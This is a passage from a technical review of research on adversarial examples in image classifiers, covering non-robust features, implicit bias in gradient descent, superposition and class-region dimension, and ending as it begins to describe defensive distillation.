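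The Restricted ImageNet scores need a different baseline because 118 of the dataset's 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs. If the test images follow those proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58 per cent. However, training on either set of new labels would not favor that answer.

Crawford's team repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026 and got 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones.

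### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

The fixed-target score is lower but is better evidence. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, with a value of 1.1, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9, so the average is 0.1. The average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network could learn this slight difference in a robust feature that people can see, and use it to classify new images correctly.

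With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" is a dog, so its visible feature has a value of −0.9. A network that learned this feature would get every new cat and dog wrong. To score well, a network has to learn something else that outweighs the misleading visible features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features contribute. He trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features, taken from a simple linear model, and tested it on CIFAR-10. With random targets it scored 23.5 per cent, well above chance. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent, but Goh compares his result with 88 per cent, which is the Restricted ImageNet score. More complex robust features might account for more of the total. With fixed targets his classifier scored 6.81 per cent, below chance, so he found no leakage there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed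 the fixed-target version partly to deal with leakage.

Their original controls support that reply. The fixed-target network scored 43.7 per cent on a test set with the true labels and 16.2 per cent when every label was moved to the next class, so it had relied more on the invisible features than on the visible ones. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the scores were 5.8 per cent with the true labels and 65.5 per cent with the moved ones.

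### Is the new network just copying the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images even without perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching about 63 per cent accuracy. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong and labelled each with the network's incorrect prediction. A new network trained on these unaltered images and wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the test set.

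Wallace regards both his experiment and the adversarial one as distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another's outputs. Distillation can work even with images unrelated to the task. He had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels correctly classified 91.04 per cent of real handwritten digits.

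Engstrom and colleagues answered that features pass from one network to the other, as they had claimed. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network that learns the same association from this mistake will classify some real frogs correctly. They added that the result holds when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights.

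Both sides can be right about the mechanism. As Wallace says, the first network determines which patterns the new training set contains. But a second network that copies the first would be highly accurate on photographs new to both only if those patterns also predict the photographs' labels.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that, for wide two-layer networks, adversarial perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from them. Under the paper's conditions, a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled images. An earlier theorem, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, required the training images to be perpendicular to one another, but it held even for perturbations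 of a few pixels. Neither theorem covers the deep networks used in the experiments.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran's objection goes further, because he built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and part of that gradient may add real features of the target. For example, if aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, an attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer.

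To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task. Each step of his attack raises the probability of the target class on the network under attack and the probability of the true class on the other ten. A perturbation that added real features of an aeroplane would mislead all eleven networks, so the search avoids such features. He tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and repeated the fixed-target experiment with the resulting images.

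| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the examples, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the examples, moved labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his adversarial examples learned only to match the visible features to the wrong labels. Yet his attack fooled the network it targeted almost as often as PGD did. We therefore can't tell from a near-total white-box success rate whether an attack exploits real patterns.

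The PGD column also weakens a reply to Nakkiran's comment, in which Engstrom and colleagues stressed that networks trained on fixed-target images rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's version, the network scored 40.4 per cent against the moved labels and 23.7 per cent against the true ones. Which features a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and its budget.

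Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is an all-black or all-white square, on a scale from −1 to 1, with random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can distinguish black from white under any perturbation of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01, about one brightness level, flipped the network's classification of almost every test image.

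To fit the wrong labels, the network has to learn exceptions around individual white squares labelled "black", and it uses the pixel noise to tell one square from another. This overfitting requires both the wrong labels and the pixel noise. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Tanay and Griffin had demonstrated the same overfitting in a linear classifier, and here it occurs in a network of a standard modern design.

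Real datasets contain wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several in MNIST and CIFAR and observed that adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of them. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary training robust, so label noise can't be the whole cause.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, although their title, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", suggests it. They defend the narrower claim that networks that use non-robust features will remain vulnerable even if every bug is fixed. Nakkiran's attack shows that a network without any non-robust features could still have bugs.

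### How many successful attacks use features?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary PGD exploits real patterns in the data and how often it exploits quirks of a single network, which they call adversarial bugs. For every network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights. They scored how much the copies' average output changed between the original image and the adversarial one. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it does between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies hardly reacted, so the attack had exploited a bug in the original network.

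The table gives the percentage of successful targeted attacks that scored below 0.1, for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, nearly all PGD successes against the ordinary network involved patterns that the other copies also used, but at 1/255 most did not. The score assumes that transfer between copies is a sign of real features, and a separate test supports this assumption. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured ordinary PGD examples, 95.1 per cent kept their target label. Only 3.9 per cent of examples made by Nakkiran's method kept theirs, and 85.7 per cent returned to the original class.

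Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at a budget of 8/255, so the low share of bugs at that budget doesn't mean that they are rare. PGD keeps raising the target's probability after the label has changed, and large perturbations allow it to add features.

Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. In Crawford's tests, SAM cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. But it didn't make the features harder to alter. Altering them took an average change of about 3 brightness levels with or without SAM, compared with 13 after adversarial training. At 8/255, the SAM network's accuracy under attack was 0.6 per cent.

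### Shared features and transfer

Non-robust features offer a simpler explanation than overfitting of why adversarial examples transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two halves of MNIST that had no images in common, but any pattern that predicts digits should appear in both halves. A perturbation that reverses such a pattern will then harm every network that relies on it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measuring each design's accuracy on the ordinary test set. The designs that scored highest were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. Five designs are few, but Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they barely transfer to other networks and a network trained on them learns almost nothing.

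*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks without access to the model, lists several other explanations, including similar weights across models and large regions of adversarial examples that models share. These could also be true if models share features, since networks that use the same patterns would probably have similar weights and overlapping regions.

Adversarially trained networks are harder to fit into this account. If they have dropped most non-robust features, adversarial examples made on them should transfer poorly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that these examples transfer more reliably than others, and attributed this to shared features that people would recognise, such as parts of objects. *RobustBlack*, however, found that examples made on highly robust models transfer less well than those made on ordinary models when the target is not robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities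 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. Two classifiers' sensitivities had almost no similarity unless both were robust, and transfer was also strongest between robust classifiers.

Near-zero similarity between ordinary networks is hard to reconcile with the claim that they all learn the same fragile patterns. Nakkiran's 52.1 per cent transfer rate was between networks of one design, which may have more in common than networks of different designs. Transfer between robust networks is less of a problem, because the formal definition counts any useful feature that the attacker can reverse within the budget as non-robust, even if people can see it. These results do contradict the common view that non-robust features are invisible noise.

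### Do other ways of learning find the same patterns?

Li and colleagues doubted that a pattern should count as a real feature if only one kind of training can use it. They compared ordinary training on labels with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same picture. The other two train it to fill in hidden patches or to remove added noise.

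The researchers used each method to train networks on the robustified images and on the control set from an ordinary network. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with ordinary training but about 0.14 or less with contrastive learning and noise removal.

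The pattern also held in reverse. A contrastive learner trained on non-robust images made from another contrastive network reached 60.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but ordinary training on those images reached only 18.7 per cent. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Perturbations designed to disrupt contrastive learning reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent, while a direct attack on its classification loss reduced it to 0.8 per cent. A simplified version of the contrastive attack reduced it to 33.2 per cent, and Li's team accept that the division between methods isn't absolute.

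Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, which is a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a label. The comparison is only partly fair, because non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered test images and a planted mark does not. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that correlates with the label, and a feature can do that even if a method that never sees labels has no reason to learn it. Li's results do count against the broader idea that non-robust features are general properties of images that any good learner would discover.

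In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. They scored 59.24 per cent on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where chance is 11 per cent, and 81.62 per cent on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50 per cent. Mouton's team attribute these scores to non-robust features alone, but they didn't run the fixed-target version, so some of the accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh measured.

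The study also tested how well the features predict labels after blurring, noise, JPEG compression and similar non-adversarial changes. On unaltered PathMNIST images, ordinary training scored 88.55 per cent and adversarial training 76.08, so giving up non-robust features reduced accuracy. On the degraded images, adversarial training did better, scoring 45.78 per cent against 24.89 for ordinary training. Networks trained only on the relabelled images fell to barely above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. The non-robust features were real patterns that predicted labels in new images of the same kind, but they lost most of their predictive value when the image quality changed.

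## Does ordinary training pick fragile networks when robust ones exist?

For some simple classification tasks, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent produces a network that a small perturbation can fool, even though another network of the same kind classifies the data just as well and resists much larger perturbations. The proofs cover two-layer networks and data with much simpler structure than photographs. For real image classifiers, the evidence comes from experiments, which leave more room for other explanations.

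### Two networks that fit the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example that works for any even number of input values, d. With d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, there are 3,072 training points. Point i has the value √d, about 55.4, in position i and zero everywhere else. The first 1,536 points belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1.

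Both networks have one hidden unit for each training point. A unit multiplies its own input value by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The network adds the outputs of the units for class +1 and subtracts those of the units for class −1. The sign of the result gives the class.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
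|---|---|---|
| Weight of each unit | 2/√d | 1/√d |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Unit's total on its own training point | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's total on any other training point | −1 | 0 |
| L2 change that flips the class | at least √d/2, or 27.7 | 2√2, or 2.8 |

On every training point, both networks output exactly +1 or −1, with the correct sign. An attacker can flip the fragile network's output on a point of class +1 by raising each of the 1,536 input values that belong to class −1 by 4/√d, or 0.072. The units for class −1 were exactly at zero, so each now outputs 0.0013. Together they output 2, which lowers the network's result from 1 to −1. In the robust network, the same change moves each of those units from −1 to about −0.997, and the ReLU still turns that into zero. To switch one of the robust network's units on or off, an attacker has to move that unit's total by 1.

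### Why training prefers small weights

With the usual losses, a network that already classifies every training point correctly can still reduce its loss by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their relative sizes settle. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where they settle if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. The network approaches a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared weights and biases while keeping the output for every training point at least 1 on the correct side of zero. A KKT point meets the standard first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the best solution overall.

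In the example, the sum of squares is 6,148 for the robust network and 3,073 for the fragile one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the biases of −1 that protect the robust network. For a linear classifier, keeping the weights small also pushes the boundary as far as possible from the data. Vardi and colleagues show that these two aims can conflict in a network with a hidden layer.

The example alone doesn't prove that training ends up at the fragile network, but the paper's main theorem does when the training points are nearly perpendicular to one another. Every KKT point is then fragile. If each class has a fixed share of the m training points, a perturbation with a length of order √(d/m) flips the classification of every one of them. The attacker adds the perturbation to points of one class and subtracts it from points of the other. The theorem holds for any number of hidden units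 and any starting weights. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against every two-layer network that training could reach, which may be another reason why adversarial examples transfer.

The theorem covers only points the network trained on, and it requires fewer of them than there are input dimensions. In experiments, Vardi's team also found fragility with more training points than dimensions. They trained networks on as many as d^1.5 random points, where d is the number of input dimensions, or about 31,600 points when d is 1,000. One small perturbation flipped the classification of every point whose score was within 10 per cent of the lowest, and at least 92 per cent of the points met that condition. Networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

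### Clusters and averages

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to data that the network hasn't seen. In their setting each class consists of several clusters, as the class "dog" might consist of breeds. There are k clusters in all, with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. A network with one unit per cluster classifies new points correctly and resists any perturbation up to √d/8. The networks that gradient descent approaches are also accurate on new points, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips their predictions on almost all of those points.

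The classes are far apart, so the data can't be the cause of the fragility. Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would withstand perturbations of order √d.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each hidden unit in the trained network points towards the average of its class's cluster centres. Such a network adds up the input's similarity to all the centres of one class and compares that sum with the sum for the other class. If there are K perpendicular centres, each of length 1, an attacker can bring the input to the boundary between the classes by moving it 1/K away from every centre in its own class and 1/K towards every centre in the other class. Together, these K steps have a length of only 1/√K, which is 0.32 for 10 clusters, 0.1 for 100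 and 0.03 for 1,000. A network that responds to each cluster separately can withstand changes of up to about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting, where only the first layer of the network is trained. After a finite number of steps, the network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy against perturbations of size on the order of √(d/k). The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which, ignoring constants, would mean ten billion input values for ten clusters. Their simulation showed the same averaging with ten clusters and only 3,072 input values, so the effect probably doesn't require d to be that large.

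### Finer labels, other activations and longer training

If averaging causes the weakness, labels that separate the clusters should help. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that when a network is trained on cluster labels instead of class labels, each hidden unit learns a single cluster. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class classifier that resists perturbations of order √d. They also constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is still fragile, so finer labels don't guarantee robustness, and gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions helps in this case.

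One experiment tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. One ResNet18 was trained on the two group labels and another on the original ten, and both had to name the group. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on ten labels kept more of its accuracy. The same happened with MNIST digits when the task was to tell odd from even. But ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses ten labels, and it still produces networks with no robust accuracy at 8/255. Each of the ten classes may contain many clusters that the network averages, although nobody has labelled those clusters and checked.

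Min and Vidal changed the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU multiplies a unit's ordinary output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that averages 25 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them. With p = 3, its response to any one cluster is therefore 4 per cent of its ordinary ReLU response, while a unit that points at a single centre keeps its full response to that cluster. They proved that a network with units for single clusters is robust for p of at least 2. They conjectured that training finds such a network when p is at least 3, and their experiments support this. Shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust on real datasets, but this result may not carry over to deep image classifiers.

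Training can be extremely slow to reach the most robust network, even when it is heading there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied about the smallest possible case, with one input number, training points at −1 and +1, and two ReLU units. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes a million steps, and halving it again takes a trillion. This is slow because the boundary's position is a number that depends on the starting weights, divided by a combination of the current weights, and those weights grow only as fast as ln(t).

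Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster. They may be right, but slow convergence alone explains little fragility. If the decision boundary is at 0.1 instead of 0, the robust distance is still 0.9 out of a possible 1.

### What robustness costs

Robustness may also require more data, a larger model or more computation than ordinary accuracy does. Salvatore and colleagues summarise a bound on data that Schmidt, Santurkar and others proved in 2018. When classes follow bell curves in d dimensions, the number of training examples needed for robust accuracy grows at least as fast as √d, far more than ordinary accuracy requires. √d is seven times as large for ImageNet images as for CIFAR-10 images. Salvatore's team connect this bound with the benefit of adding artificially generated images to defenders' training sets.

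In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved the bound on size for networks that fit their training data exactly. Under certain assumptions, such a network needs about d times as many parameters as fitting the data alone would take for its output to also change slowly enough with the input that small perturbations can't move it far. This suggests that robustness requires a large network, but Frei and colleagues stress that their own theorem holds for networks of any width. Gradient descent may still produce a fragile network even when the network is large enough to be robust.

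Robust classifiers can also be too hard to compute. In 2018 Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that a simple linear classifier learns easily. A modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier for this task, but they proved that no efficient algorithm from a broad class, those that learn from statistical averages over the data, can find it. The task is artificial, so the proof shows that this obstacle is possible, but not that it arises with photographs.

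### More features than dimensions

The averaging networks have enough units to give each cluster its own, but they don't do so. Another explanation concerns networks that don't have enough room for all their features. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. This is a narrower meaning of "feature" than the one Ilyas and colleagues use. A layer with 500 dimensions has only 500 directions at right angles to one another. To store more features than that, it has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide.

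Overlap causes interference. If a feature has strength a and overlaps a target feature by 0.05, the network's reading of the target moves by 0.05a. An ordinary photograph activates few features at a time. Five fully active features would move the target's reading by 0.25, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels errors of that size. An attacker can activate features in combinations that photographs never produce. If 400 features each overlap the target by 0.05 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05, the reading moves by

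400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.0

which is as much as if the target feature had appeared at full strength.

How much the attacker gains from this overlap depends on the norm. Suppose the attacker can set the strength of each feature directly, which is roughly how the toy models below work. If no feature may move by more than 0.05, raising the target feature alone adds 0.05 to its reading, and raising the other 400 as well brings the gain to 1.05, or 21 times as much. If the perturbation is limited to an L2 length of 1, the largest possible gain is 1 without overlap and only 1.41 with it. With real images, the attacker can change features only by changing pixels, and interference in one layer can feed into the next.

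### Controlling superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, built on a toy model by Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features appear. When every feature is present in every input, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, but when features are rare, they seldom interfere with each other and the network stores more.

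The researchers trained 30 networks, with features present between 100 and 10 per cent of the time, and attacked each one with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as an average input. The more features a network packed into each dimension, the more damage the attack did. The correlation was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had designed. The one dip occurred where networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The attack was meant to spoil the reconstruction, not to change a label, so this is evidence about the mechanism more than about classifiers.

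In the reverse experiment, training the toy networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. In one pair compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The networks trained on attacked inputs were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as the number.

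In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy classifier instead. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the labeling rule is known, the researchers could recompute the true class after every perturbation and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

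For this network, the L2 perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that maps inputs into the bottleneck, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. An input value for some unrelated class therefore changes in proportion to how far that class's direction overlaps the difference between the two. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That agreement isn't surprising, because the main version of the network is linear and the gradient of the score difference is the same formula.

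Removing the compression is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the bottleneck as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. Robust accuracy fell steadily when they kept the bottleneck's size fixed and added classes. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

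The same model offers an explanation for transfer. The researchers trained networks with different random starting weights on three kinds of data, with seven classes in two dimensions, and tested adversarial examples made for one network on another.

| How evidence for different classes occurs together | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In fixed pairs of classes | 33% |
| In a cycle, with neighbouring classes often together | 98% |

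Classes that often occur together interfere most, so training favors arrangements that keep their interference low. With independent data, training can produce almost any arrangement, and each network ends up with a different one. With cyclic data, training produces only one arrangement, apart from rotations, and a rotation doesn't change which inputs the attacker should alter. Real networks trained on similar photographs may share interference patterns for the same reason. This explanation is compatible with the one based on shared non-robust features, since both attribute transfer to the data.

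### Superposition in trained image models

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers can't count how many it packs into each dimension. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a long list. They applied them to ImageNet ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained to resist L2 perturbations of length 0, 1, 3 or 5. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

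Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for the better reconstruction. Even if they are right that less superposition explains it, it is unclear whether less superposition makes a network robust or results from robustness. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so a robust network may have less superposition simply because it has fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness followed.

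In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary image activated an average of 126 autoencoder features, an FGSM image 128 and a PGD image 351. The increase under PGD fits the interference theory, since an attack that works through interference should activate many features. But any strong attack that pushes activations away from their usual values might do the same, so the increase doesn't distinguish this theory from other explanations.

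To control one part of a real classifier, Stevinson's team inserted a bottleneck just before the final layer of vision transformers. They then measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. For example, an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also lowers the score for "horse" and raises the score for "ship". A correlation of 1 would mean that the overlaps fully predict these side effects.

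| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 2 dimensions | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between overlaps and side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

A network can also compress its activations without a built-in bottleneck. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

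These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks, not how many attacks succeeded. In the last column of the table, there are as many dimensions as classes and the class directions overlap little, yet the researchers still had successful attacks to analyse. Overlap in the final layer explains few of the side effects in that case. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but the researchers have only preliminary results for those layers.

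Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but say they haven't shown that it is necessary. Linear classifiers suggest that it isn't necessary, because FGSM fools them even though they have no hidden layer in which features could overlap. The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper therefore claims more than either set of experiments supports.

### How much of image space does a class fill?

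Salvatore and colleagues looked at the problem from the side of the input. For each class, they studied the set of all possible images to which a network gives that label with a probability above 90 per cent. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passed 90 per cent. They then measured how many dimensions the samples span, mainly with the participation ratio:

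(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions.

| Images of one class | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
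| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network's samples. The images that CLIP matches strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" also filled most of the available dimensions, as did those it matches with a string of random letters. Samples from ordinary networks look like noise to people.

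Salvatore's team propose that this causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. A few samples from the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. These came from classes whose regions had unusually low dimensions, between 80 and about 300.

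### The distance formula

To connect dimension with distance, the researchers used a toy model in which a class region is an ellipsoid. It extends in d of the D directions and is completely flat in the rest. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. In each of the D − d flat directions, the ellipsoid can't reach towards the image, so the whole 1/6 remains. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance of R.

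With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional region of any reasonable size is about 22.6 away, as far as another random image. If the region extends in all 3,072 directions, the formula's first term disappears. Salvatore's team put the squared distance in that case at about 50, or a distance of 7.1. Their formula gives about 11, or a distance of 3.3, if the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30 as in their simulation. Both distances are much shorter than 22.6, so the toy model explains why regions get closer as their dimension rises. But both are still longer than 1.74, the largest L2 change allowed by the standard attack budget of 8/255.

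Size matters in the formula as much as dimension. A region that extends in every direction but has a radius of only 1 would still be 21.6 away.

### Is high dimension the cause?

The sampling method makes the measured dimension hard to interpret. Each sample begins as noise and stops as soon as it enters the region. Samples that move only a little remain mostly noise, so their measured dimension is close to that of noise. The CIFAR-10 estimates used a million samples. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the ordinary network's was 3,060. This confirms that nearly any noise image is a short step from an image the network confidently labels "cat", but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the whole region. The method also creates part of the link between dimension and distance, because samples that travel less look more like the noise they started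 from.

Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities change continuously. An image with a probability above 90 per cent therefore has a small ball of images around it that are also above 90 per cent. In a robust network, that ball should if anything be larger. The participation ratio is useful, but it measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions, not the dimension of the region. The comparison with people is also loose, because the figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, and people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures.

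The threshold of 90 per cent may have lowered the figures for robust networks in particular. These networks usually give their correct answers a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 95 per cent or more for ordinary ones, so the threshold picks out a more extreme part of their regions. The researchers also had to add noise or momentum to the search for some networks, mostly the more robust ones, which may have lowered the figures too. They left out networks that use gradient masking, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks.

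In appendix tests that started the search from natural images instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter but ranked the networks in much the same way. However, a link between distance and robustness is close to true by definition. If a network labels a picture of a dog correctly under every perturbation within the budget, its "cat" region can't come within that budget of the picture.

The correlation across the 18 networks could have several causal explanations. High dimension may make networks fragile, as Salvatore's team believe. Or adversarial training may make a network insensitive to most directions in image space, which would both make it robust and lower the dimension of its class regions. One of the networks had 43 per cent robust accuracy even though the dimensions of its class regions ranged from about 1,400 to 3,016, so a network can become much more robust before these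 dimensions fall much. Nobody had trained any of the 18 to reduce this dimension directly. Training a network to do so without adversarial examples, and then attacking it, would be a far better test of whether high dimension causes fragility than adding more networks to the correlation.

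## Why did so many defences fail once attacks were adapted to them?

Many defences failed because they blocked particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The usual attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can look almost unbreakable, even if changing pixels by a few brightness levels would still make the model misclassify every image. An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence and gets around whatever blocks the gradient. When researchers tried such attacks, success rates often returned to nearly 100 per cent.

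### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported impressive figures for an early defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST digits and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10.

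The defence changes the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the raw score z of each label into a probability:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives each training image at that temperature.
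3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

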